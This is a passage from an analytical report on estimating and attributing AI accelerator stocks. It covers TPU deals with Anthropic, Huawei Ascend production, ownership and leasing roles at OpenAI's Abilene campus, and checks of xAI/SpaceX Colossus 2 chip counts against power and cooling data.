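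Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Most of them are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's capacity. Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips but has published little about how many.

### TPUs for outside companies

Epoch AI assigns TPUs to Google partly because they go into Google's own infrastructure, though this is becoming less true. According to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*, Google's Thomas Kurian said the company makes money from TPUs by renting them out in its cloud, selling them for installation in customers' data centres, and selling them through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone.

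Google first included TPU sales in its cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so that quarter's total of $24.77 billion mixes hardware sales with ordinary cloud rental. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates TPU sales, excluding cloud rental, at $12 billion for 2026 and over $135 billion by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips*. Morgan Stanley expects $108 billion in 2028.

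Anthropic is the best-documented outside customer. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million TPUs, needing over a gigawatt of power. ServerNews' *Anthropic купит сотни тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Google TPU напрямую у Broadcom*, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that these came by two routes:

| | Rented from Google Cloud | Bought in Broadcom's racks |
|---|---|---|
| Reported number | 600,000 | 400,000 |
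| Reported value | About $42 billion | About $10 billion |
| Owner | Google | An investment vehicle, for at least part |
| Building | Google's own or leased | TeraWulf and Cipher Mining |
| On-site setup and remote support | Google | Fluidstack, a neocloud |
| User | Anthropic | Anthropic |

TeraWulf and Cipher Mining are data-centre operators that started out mining cryptocurrency. Google guarantees Fluidstack's contracts with both and owns part of TeraWulf, so Google's name appears even on the route where it doesn't own the hardware.

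In December 2025 Broadcom confirmed that Anthropic was the buyer behind a $10 billion order, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). *Anthropic's $21B Broadcom Order Signals TPU Momentum vs Nvidia* (2025) adds a second order of $11 billion and notes that Broadcom delivers complete racks, which affects how many TPUs the money buys. The reported $10 billion for 400,000 TPUs is $25,000 each, about twice what Epoch AI thinks Google pays for the bare module. At $25,000 each, the two orders, worth $21 billion, would buy 840,000 TPUs. Using the $12,000 module price instead would give 1.75 million.

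Anthropic leases these racks rather than owning them, under terms that changed in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that a unit of the investment firm Apollo set up a company that buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, investors lent $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. If Anthropic stopped paying and a sale of the chips did not cover the debt, Broadcom would have to repay the holders of $30 billion of it. Broadcom does not guarantee the other $4.5 billion.

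The June financing probably covers many of the racks that Anthropic had already ordered. At the October ratio of a million TPUs to a little over a gigawatt, 840,000 TPUs would need nearly a gigawatt, and Broadcom said the deployment was already under way. If the financing does cover those racks, adding the $21 billion of orders to the $34.5 billion of debt would count the same hardware twice.

A further agreement gives Anthropic about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, mostly in the United States, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027* reports that, according to Broadcom's securities filing, this capacity depends on Anthropic's commercial performance. It therefore belongs in a forecast rather than a count of existing chips.

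It is less clear whose data centres hold the TPUs that Meta uses. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* confirms that Meta uses TPUs in production but, despite the headline, says their location is unclear. Meta reportedly signed a multi-year agreement to rent TPUs, and if so, they may well be in Google's buildings.

### Huawei's chips and where the parts come from

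Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators, builds them into complete systems and runs its own cloud. US export controls cut it off from the best factories, so the supply of parts largely determines how many accelerators it can make.

Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two compute dies of about 665 square millimetres each and 128 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI reports that a teardown found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the US restrictions of December 2024. Epoch AI thinks this stockpile was enough for one to two million Ascend chips and expects it to run out in 2026.

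The new Ascend 950 relies much more on Chinese suppliers. SMIC, China's leading foundry, is expected to make most of its dies. Each die is only about 400 square millimetres, probably because SMIC would lose too many larger ones to defects. One version, the 950PR, seems to use slower memory, possibly from the Chinese maker CXMT, instead of HBM. A second version, the 950DT, uses the scarce HBM.

The broker Bernstein, the news agency Bloomberg, the US Commerce Department and SemiAnalysis gave widely differing estimates of Huawei's output in 2025. The last column of the table uses Epoch AI's ratios, which are about 0.35 of an H100 for the older 910B and 0.77 for the 910C.

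| Source | 910B | 910C | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 556,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 392,000 |
| Bloomberg | No figure | 300,000 | At least 231,000 |
| Commerce Department | 200,000 of both together | | 70,000–154,000 |

Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI follows SemiAnalysis's estimate because it is much more detailed than the others. This is reasonable, but it means the top two rows are not independent.

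Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026: 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT. About 80,000 of the 950DTs would depend on smuggled HBM. An estimate based on HBM supply would miss the 950PRs, which are half the total.

The 1.5 million chips have as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. The number of chips produced nearly doubles from 2025, but their total computing power rises by only about two-thirds, because a 950 counts as only half an H100. Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip, but by Epoch's own figures the 910C has more computing power.

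Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. This comparison uses TPP, whereas Epoch AI's sales data use 8-bit speed. Huawei's share would be somewhat higher by 8-bit speed, because Nvidia's B300 counts as only about 2.5 H100s on that measure, compared with 3.4 by TPP.

The Council on Foreign Relations goes further, claiming that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output. This implies that Huawei's current output is less than 0.5% of Nvidia's expected 2027 output, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's numbers unless the Council leaves out chips made from foreign parts. Both organisations agree that the gap is very large.

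Huawei keeps some Ascend chips instead of selling them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia where Huawei owns the chips, with an estimated capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks it contains both 910Bs and 910Cs. That capacity would take about 105,000 chips if they were all 910Cs and about 231,000 if they were all 910Bs, so an inspector couldn't tell from the capacity alone how many chips to expect.

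### One pod and one CloudMatrix in H100-equivalents

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs and 192 host processors across 16 racks, using 6,912 optical modules, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. The conversions are:

- Ironwood pod: 9,216 × 2.3 = about 21,200 H100-equivalents
- CloudMatrix 384: 384 × 0.77 = about 296 H100-equivalents

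One full pod therefore equals about 72 CloudMatrix systems in arithmetic. The comparison changes if memory is what matters:

| | Ironwood pod | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 9,216 | 384 |
| Compute dies | 18,432 | 768 |
| H100-equivalents | 21,200 | 296 |
| Total HBM | 1,769 terabytes | 49 terabytes |
| H100s with the same total HBM | 22,100 | 614 |

The pod has about as much memory as the H100s it is supposed to equal, but the CloudMatrix has twice as much as its equivalent of 296 H100s, so it could hold a model that would not fit on them. The conversion also understates its network. Each 910C can send 400 gigabytes a second to the rest of the system. An H100 can send slightly more to the other seven on its baseboard, but 296 H100s would be spread over 37 servers.

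The figure of 296 also depends on Epoch AI's assumption that the 910C's 8-bit speed, which Huawei has not published, is twice its 16-bit speed. If the chip were no faster at 8 bits, the system would count as only about 150 H100-equivalents, although its TPP would be the same.

Users don't get peak speeds, either. SemiAnalysis thinks Nvidia and AMD overstate theirs, and that Nvidia's H100 generation reached only about 80% of its peak even in artificial tests. It believes TPUs may come closer to their peak in real work, in which case 21,200 is too low for the pod. The figure for the CloudMatrix is probably too high, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help the Chinese developer DeepSeek train a model on Ascends, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

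## Establishing who owns, houses, operates and rents the hardware

Counts of accelerators based on factory output or sales do not show who controls them afterwards. It is best to identify the owner, host, operator and renter separately, because one company may fill several of these roles and different documents prove each one.

| Role | What the company does | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Holds legal title to the accelerators | Purchase invoice, asset register |
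| Lender | Pays for hardware or buildings and may seize them if the borrower defaults | Loan agreement, public notice of the lender's claim |
| Landlord | Provides the building or hall | Deed, lease |
| Power and cooling operator | Runs substations, generators and chillers | Power contract, permits |
| Hardware operator | Installs, repairs and updates the machines | Service contract, management logs |
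| Cloud seller | Sells time on the accelerators | Customer contract, bills |
| Reseller | Buys cloud time and sells it on | Contracts with both sides |
| Tenant | Rents space for its machines | Lease |
| Model developer | Decides what runs | User accounts, job records |

Knowing who legally owns the hardware may reveal little by itself. One example is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose purchases of Nvidia hardware drew the attention of US investigators.

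### Four common arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a hyperscaler runs its own hardware in its own building. Google runs services such as its Gemini assistant this way, according to the OECD. Because one firm fills nearly every role, few invoices or leases pass between companies, and an outsider has to rely on land deeds, building permits and power contracts.

Hyperscalers and neoclouds also put accelerators in buildings they lease. Microsoft leases a development in Childress, Texas, from the data-centre company Iren, according to TechRadar's *Massive 1.5 million sq ft data center campus planned for West Texas*. In Dickens County, Texas, CoreWeave's partner is Galaxy, a cryptocurrency company that has moved into data centres. The Texas Spur's *$20.5M tax abatement paves way for Galaxy growth in Dickens County* reports that Galaxy's tax agreement values this phase of its plant, with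 200 megawatts of gross power, at about $1 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates a cost of $7.8 billion for two buildings with 206 megawatts of IT power, apparently including the accelerators. Galaxy's figure therefore probably excludes most of the hardware, which would belong to its tenant, CoreWeave.

Other companies keep their own servers in a colocation hall. Crusoe, an AI cloud company that started out mining cryptocurrency, agreed to put some of its GPUs in an Icelandic data centre owned by the landlord atNorth, according to Data Center Dynamics. In Texas, Crusoe is itself a landlord. Saxena (2026) reports in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* that when colocation tenants move, they have to run the old and new installations in parallel. An inspector who finds a tenant's machines at two addresses may therefore be seeing a move in progress.

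In the fourth arrangement, a financing company owns the hardware and leases it to the user. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic has five-year equipment leases for TPUs, citing its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by 30 June, had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Most of Anthropic's hardware would therefore not appear among its own purchases.

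News reports give larger totals based on the same filing. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, while Tom's Hardware estimates roughly $800 billion of contracts for TPUs and GPUs. These totals probably overlap with the leases, so adding them together would count some spending twice. Forlini also reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, which would let it take on some of the roles it now pays others to fill.

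Contracts for a site's building, power and chips run for different lengths of time. Some of Anthropic's power deals last 20 years, while its chip leases last five. A building on a 15-year lease could hold three successive sets of accelerators on five-year leases, so an old record can have the correct address but list serial numbers for accelerators that have since been replaced.

### Who has each part of OpenAI's Abilene campus

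OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings and is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre scheme led by OpenAI and its partners. At least six companies have a part in it:

| Part of the campus | Company | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Land and substations | Lancium | Local development agency's account |
| On-site gas plant | Crusoe | Crusoe executive's statement |
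| Buildings | Joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary | Press release, state building filings |
| Construction loans | Banks led by JPMorgan | Lawyers' press release, trade press |
| Lease of the buildings | Oracle | Local development agency's account, trade press |
| Accelerators | Oracle | News reports, Epoch AI's assessment |
| Cloud service | Oracle | Oracle's fact sheet |
| AI models | OpenAI | Oracle's fact sheet |

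According to the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), Lancium owns the campus and leases part of the land to Crusoe. Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing* gives the leased area as 900 acres. Crusoe (2024) announced that it would "own and develop" the data centre, which can only mean the buildings, and it soon shared ownership of those with investors. TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* reports that Lancium has its own financing of $600 million and calls the company the site's developer, a term others use for Crusoe.

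Power comes through both companies. Lancium built a 200-megawatt substation and started building a second, 1-gigawatt one. Saxena reports that Crusoe built a 300-megawatt gas plant because the grid connection was late, and that in September 2026 Crusoe was combining gas and grid power.

The buildings belong to a $15 billion joint venture of Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl and a smaller investment firm, Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to Crusoe (2025). Blue Owl's lawyers describe the first phase in Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025) as a $3.4 billion venture with a $2.3 billion construction loan. Bisnow gives $11.6 billion for the second phase. Of this, $7.1 billion was a loan from a group led by JPMorgan, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025). If the first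 loan is part of the $3.4 billion, the figures fit together:

- Total: $3.4 billion + $11.6 billion = $15 billion
- Loans: $2.3 billion + $7.1 billion = $9.4 billion
- Investors' own money: $15 billion − $9.4 billion = $5.6 billion

Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake* quotes a Financial Times report of $9.6 billion in loans and about $5 billion in cash. The money is for construction, and the accelerators are bought separately.

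Texas publishes filings for large building works, but they can be hard to use for identifying a site's owner and tenant. Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists Crusoe Energy Systems as the owner of Building 3 and the tenant as "Not Assigned". Five weeks later, the department registered the interior work on Building 4 under a different owner, "Data Center 3-8 Hold Co, LLC", with a person's name in the tenant field instead of a company's. Neither filing mentions Oracle, OpenAI or Blue Owl. Both use the name "Project Plaid", while Bisnow calls the development "Project Ludicrous".

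An investigator can find both filings by searching for the street address or the owner's phone number, which is the same in both. Searching for the famous names would find neither. According to the filings, the tenant did not provide the money for the $384 million of interior work, which is evidence that the landlord paid for it.

Kirkland & Ellis described the tenant only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant". A later document from the Development Corporation of Abilene named Oracle. The 15-year term comes from press reports quoted by Siegler. The Financial Times reported that Stargate itself had not invested in the site, so the project's name does not indicate who owns the site.

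The evidence for who owns the accelerators is weaker. The Financial Times reported in 2025, citing unnamed people, that Oracle would buy about 400,000 GB200s for about $40 billion and lease the computing power to OpenAI. Epoch AI also lists Oracle as the owner. But Oracle has since said that some customers with large AI contracts pay for GPUs in advance or buy the GPUs and supply them to Oracle. Verdict reported that this hardware was worth $75 billion in total by the end of Oracle's 2026 financial year. If any of it went to Abilene, OpenAI may have paid for some of the accelerators there or may own them. Researchers would need the purchase contracts, not just a lease of the building, to settle this.

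It is clearer who runs and uses the machines. An Oracle fact sheet (2025), marked as internal but posted on a congressman's website, says the campus runs on Oracle's cloud and provides computing power to OpenAI.

Statements about who owns, operates or rents a site need dates because these arrangements change. According to Siegler, Elon Musk's company xAI walked away from a deal with Oracle to use the Abilene site, and Microsoft later declined to take on the lease. In September 2025, Oracle's fact sheet mentioned a possible 600-megawatt expansion nearby. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* reports that the expansion was first meant for OpenAI and Oracle but went to Microsoft. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the owner, while TechRadar expects it to lease the space. In either case, still crediting every Crusoe building in Abilene to OpenAI would eventually overstate OpenAI's computing power by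 an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

### Three announcements of the same accelerators

In May 2025 Crusoe announced that each of the eight buildings in Abilene would hold up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, or up to 400,000 in total. Oracle's chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, told investors that "our SuperCluster" there had received more than 96,000, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI announced that Oracle had begun delivering the first GB200 racks in June 2025. These accounts cover some of the same hardware, which is easy to miss because Crusoe described planned capacity, Oracle described deliveries, and OpenAI described the arrival of machines for its own use.

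On 10 September 2026 Magouyrk said that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, to the customer. At 50,000 accelerators per building, that is 300,000. Crusoe could truthfully announce that its buildings house 300,000 accelerators, Oracle that it owns 300,000 and OpenAI that it uses 300,000. These are the same accelerators, so adding the three figures would give a false total of 900,000.

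It is also unclear what unit these counts use. Crusoe's release lists "50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s" per building, but a GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 accelerators, so taken literally each building would hold 3.6 million accelerators. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* counts the 400,000 GB200s as boards with two accelerators each, for a total of 800,000. Tom's Hardware similarly converts Oracle's 96,000 to nearly 200,000 GPUs.

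The reported price of $40 billion fits heise online's higher count better. For 400,000 accelerators it would be $100,000 each, whereas Morgan Stanley's price for a GB300 rack works out at about $55,000 per accelerator. But the available power fits the lower count better. Each building has 103 megawatts for computing equipment, which allows 2.1 kilowatts for each of 50,000 accelerators but only 1.0 for each of 100,000, and a GB200 rack can draw about 1.7 kilowatts per accelerator. The lower count is more likely to be right, because Oracle itself stated the power figure, while the price came from unnamed people and may include other equipment.

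Epoch AI puts the whole campus at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, which matches 400,000 accelerators at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. Only 764,000 of these are in the six buildings that Oracle said it had delivered, and Epoch AI assumes that "delivered" means the chips are installed and ready to use. It infers from the pace of construction that the last two buildings are operating.

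### What each company can observe

As at most shared sites, no company at Abilene has complete information. The table shows what each role normally lets a company observe, although contracts can widen or narrow this.

| Role | Can normally observe | May not know |
|---|---|---|
| Owner or lender | Serial numbers at purchase, payments, inspection reports | Whether the hardware has moved since |
| Landlord | Total power, deliveries, access logs | Serial numbers, remote users |
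| Power and cooling operator | Power and heat over time, often by hall | Number and model of accelerators |
| Hardware operator | Serial numbers, temperatures, faults, how busy each accelerator is | What a job is for |
| Cloud seller | Accounts, payments, hours and pattern of use | What a job is for, the customer's own customers |
| Reseller | Its direct customer's name and payments | Where the machines are, any further resale |
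| Tenant | Its own machines and staff | Other tenants' machines |
| Model developer | Its jobs, data and users | Who owns or financed the machines |

A data-centre landlord can tell from the power meter that a hall is busy. If the tenant owns the machines, the landlord may have recorded how many crates arrived, but it has no particular reason to open them. It would probably notice if half the racks were removed, so its access logs and loading-dock records are useful when hardware disappears.

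A cloud operator can tell far more about how the hardware is used. If one account uses 20,000 accelerators continuously for two months, the customer is probably training a large model. The operator still can't be sure what the model is for, especially if the customer rents whole servers and installs its own software. The same machines can also be used for different tasks from hour to hour. Anthropic runs its computing power as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the pool among training, research and serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026.

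A cloud operator's customer may have customers of its own. Oracle's contract and payments identify OpenAI, for example, but OpenAI holds the records of who uses ChatGPT. If a customer buys through a reseller, the cloud operator might have only the reseller's name. This is one reason governments have begun to require checks on cloud customers.

Local governments are an underused source. Haskell County's *Tax Abatement Agreement*, for a data centre elsewhere in Texas, requires the project company to send a letter certifying when each phase starts commercial operation and outlining the improvements in it. The county may inspect the property before or after it receives the letter. The agreement counts both equipment and buildings as investment, so the resulting tax records could help an investigator estimate how much hardware the site holds, but they would not identify who uses it remotely.

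### Landlords, lenders and customers in a company's accounts

Companies that sell shares or bonds to the public have to disclose debts and leases that they leave out of press releases. Oracle is much larger than a neocloud, but its filings show how a cloud company can depend on landlords, lenders and a few customers. On 30 November 2025, Oracle had about $100 billion of long-term borrowings, up from $85 billion at the end of its previous financial year. Its long-term operating lease liabilities grew from $11.5 billion to $16.3 billion over the same period.

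By September 2026, customers had contracted to pay Oracle $664 billion for future services (Oracle, 2026). The OECD reports that OpenAI signed a $300 billion deal with Oracle in 2025. If nearly all of that is still outstanding, OpenAI accounts for about 45% of the total. Oracle's lenders are therefore also exposed to OpenAI. So is the joint venture that owns the Abilene buildings, because Oracle needs OpenAI's payments to justify the rent.

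CoreWeave depends on others in similar ways. Blue Owl and two other firms have a $5 billion venture to build data centres for CoreWeave, according to Bisnow. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and is obliged through 2032 to buy any capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell, according to the OECD. If CoreWeave lost a large customer, Nvidia could be renting back accelerators it had sold.

An investigator should look in a neocloud's annual report for the largest customers' shares of revenue, the leases that have not started and the loans secured on accelerators. The revenue shares can give a rough idea of who uses the hardware. Suppose a neocloud owns 100,000 accelerators and gets 60% of its revenue from one customer. If every customer pays the same hourly price, that customer uses about 60,000 of them. Large customers usually get a discount, though, and if this one pays 20% less per hour than the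 rest, it uses about 65,000.

If a neocloud defaults on a loan secured by its accelerators, the lenders may be able to take them and sell them without moving them. The owner would change while the serial numbers and address stayed the same, and no customs entry or delivery note would record the sale.

### How the world's computing power is divided

Epoch AI publishes the best public estimate of who owns AI hardware. Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google owns the largest share, around 25% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that comes from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

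The other 29% belongs to Chinese companies, xAI and a mixed category called "Other". Epoch AI thinks neoclouds are probably the most important group in "Other", but it has no complete breakdown. If the world total is 15 million H100-equivalents, the five hyperscalers would own about 10.7 million and everyone else about 4.4 million.

Huawei's production gives a rough minimum for China's share. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 production at 530,000 H100-equivalents, about 3.5% of 15 million. Chinese companies also own Nvidia chips and older Huawei chips, so their share should be higher.

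AI developers own little of the computing power they use. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of the computing power it used, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs.

For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from the company's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, compares the result with what each company says it spends on equipment, and adjusts some shares, for example by raising Meta's. It then applies the shares to its estimate of Nvidia's sales.

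Suppose Nvidia sells a million accelerators in a quarter and the five hyperscalers buy half. If analysts attribute 20% of that half to one company, they estimate that it bought 100,000 accelerators. Raising its share to 24% raises the estimate to 120,000 and lowers the combined estimate for the other four by 20,000. Splitting the accelerators by how much each company spent with Nvidia can also mislead, because a company that bought a lot of networking equipment would be credited with accelerators it never received.

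It is also unclear whether Nvidia's half covers four companies or five. If it covers only four, the fifth company's purchases are additional, and the hyperscalers' total is higher. Epoch AI's newsletter puts the share of the world's computing power that the five companies control at about two-thirds, while its detailed analysis puts it at 71%, a difference of about 650,000 H100-equivalents out of 15 million.

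The shares would be different if hardware were counted by user, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does for five leading developers. The Abilene hardware would then count under OpenAI instead of Oracle. At the end of 2025, the two finished buildings there had about 255,000 H100-equivalents, and moving them to OpenAI's count would lower the five hyperscalers' share from 71% to about 69%.

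## Checking claimed numbers against a data centre's power and size

Most published counts of accelerators at a site come from the companies that own or use them. An outsider can check these counts against electricity, because every accelerator needs power and turns nearly all of it into heat, which the site has to remove. The basic calculation is:

accelerators = IT power ÷ power per accelerator

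The power per accelerator has to include a share of the power used by networking and storage equipment. The result is a maximum, because some of the halls may be empty.

### Estimating IT power

Epoch AI distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse in satellite images by looking for a combination of cooling units beside or on top of the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. It then combines several kinds of evidence about the site's power.

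| Evidence | What it helps to estimate | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment in satellite images | Heat the site can remove | The builder may install it long before the accelerators |
| Air-quality permit | Capacity of backup generators or gas turbines | Plans change, and backups may cover only part of the load |
| Grid filing | Maximum supply from the grid | It leaves out on-site power plants |
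| Company filing | Megawatts or accelerators | "Installed" may not mean "running" |

For cooling equipment, Epoch AI uses a model based on the specifications of hundreds of products, which predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans. The formula is:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. For seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from the water flow stated in a permit. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because Epoch AI had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

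Permits and grid filings usually give power for the whole site, including cooling. To get IT power, Epoch AI divides by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for most other companies. A 140-megawatt site would have about 117 megawatts of IT power if Google ran it and 100 if a typical neocloud did.

Grid filings can also understate a data centre's power. Cleanview cites a May 2025 utility document showing that Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre in Memphis, received 150 megawatts from the grid and had requested 150 more. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts its IT power at 340 megawatts, which exceeds the combined 300. Gas turbines presumably supply the rest.

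Sources rarely agree exactly. Epoch AI found six estimates of the total power of each building in Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Using 190 instead would raise the estimated number of accelerators per building from about 50,000 to 65,000.

According to Epoch AI, AI data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average. Dividing average metered consumption by an accelerator's maximum power would therefore undercount the accelerators in a full building by 20–40%.

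### Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is a newer site in Memphis that xAI started and SpaceX now owns. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that it had 946 megawatts of IT power in June 2026. A GB200 rack draws about 1.7 kilowatts per accelerator, so:

946,000 kW ÷ 1.7 kW = about 556,000 accelerators.

On 25 September Elon Musk said 550,000 chips were working there, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. The close match is mostly a coincidence, because the figure of 1.7 kilowatts per chip leaves out the power used by equipment outside the rack.

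SpaceX's S-1 gives better figures. It lists 110,000 GB200s with about 210 megawatts, 110,000 GB300s with 220 megawatts, and a next phase of at least 220,000 GB300s with over 400 megawatts. That makes 440,000 accelerators and roughly 830 megawatts. Epoch AI interprets this as server power and adds 14% for other computing equipment:

- 830 MW × 1.14 = 946 MW
- 946,000 kW ÷ 440,000 = 2.15 kW per accelerator

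Epoch AI's power estimate of 946 megawatts implies 440,000 accelerators, 110,000 fewer than Musk claimed three months later. That power figure comes from the company's own filing. Independent evidence gives somewhat lower figures. The visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts, or 395,000 accelerators, and the power equipment could support about 900 megawatts.

The answer depends heavily on what is inside the building. Every row of the table uses 946 megawatts of IT power, and all but the first include the extra 14%.

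| Assumption | Power per accelerator | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 racks only, no other equipment | 1.7 kW | 556,000 |
| GB200s and GB300s, halls full | 2.15 kW | 440,000 |
| GB200s and GB300s, halls half full | 2.15 kW | 220,000 |
| H100s, halls full | 1.45 kW | 650,000 |
| Vera Rubin, halls full | 2.9–3.5 kW | 270,000–330,000 |

Mistaking the chip generation distorts the estimate of computing power more than the estimate of the chip count. The 650,000 H100s would supply 650,000 H100-equivalents, whereas Epoch AI counts the 440,000 Blackwell accelerators as 1,112,000. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) projects that the site's IT power will grow by two-thirds by 2028, from 237 to 395 megawatts, while its computing power grows 4.5-fold as Google installs newer TPUs. When Epoch AI doesn't know what hardware a site has, it assumes the owner installed whatever the owner was buying one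 quarter earlier.

Satellite images show a data centre's cooling equipment but not its racks, so a half-full hall can look the same as a full one. Thermal images from drones can help tell them apart, because idle cooling equipment gives off little heat.

### Musk's earlier and later claims

In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested reports that the site was supposed to have 550,000 Blackwell accelerators but that Epoch AI could find only 350 megawatts of cooling. At 2.15 kilowatts per accelerator, that would be enough for about 163,000. Epoch AI's own timeline lists only 110,000 accelerators at the site in January, because some of the new cooling was unfinished. This is consistent with SemiAnalysis's count of 119 chillers in August 2025, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s.

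The newest estimate is higher. On 30 November 2026 Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which implies about 580,000 accelerators. Three days earlier it had listed 946 megawatts. The site did not add 300 megawatts in three days, so the date of an estimate can be far from the date of the change it describes.

Musk's September figure of 550,000 may therefore have been right, or only slightly early. But Heffernan's *SpaceX* quotes him promising another 220,000 within a week and 220,000 more in November, for a total of 990,000. That many would need about 2.1 gigawatts of IT power, far more than Epoch AI has found.

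Part of the disagreement may be over whether to count all installed accelerators or only those running. Heffernan also quotes a SpaceX quarterly report that gives 1.4 gigawatts of "nameplate compute draw" at the end of June, meaning the number of accelerators installed multiplied by the power of each. If Colossus 1 accounts for about 0.3 gigawatts, the other 1.1 would fit 550,000 accelerators at 2 kilowatts each. SpaceX could then have installed 550,000 by June without being able to run them all. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, says it is unclear how much of the company's capacity in Memphis is running and how much is installed without power.

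The Decoder adds up the figures in the S-1 to about 540,000 accelerators across both Colossus sites, including 100,000 H100s and some hardware that was still planned. Although this total is close to Musk's 550,000, it therefore doesn't confirm his figure.

The site's power supply gives only a loose upper limit. Tom's Hardware reports 89 gas turbines with a combined capacity of about 2.5 gigawatts, but SpaceX will eventually be allowed to run only about half of that. The regional utility has since connected the site to the grid. According to Skidmore, Musk said this would add almost a gigawatt, but the utility did not confirm it.

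### Coverage and error

Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 946 megawatts, the range is roughly 680 to 1,320 megawatts, or 310,000 to 620,000 Blackwell accelerators. Musk's figure of 550,000 is inside that range, but his January claim was clearly wrong as a statement about running hardware.

Other analysts' estimates can differ from one another. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* says Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle campus to be the first to reach a gigawatt, whereas SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis sells its model privately. Epoch AI publishes its method, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* criticises Epoch AI for not explaining in detail how to analyse satellite images.

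At the end of November, Epoch AI's database had 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the usual threshold for inclusion at about 100 megawatts at completion, with a lower threshold for other countries.

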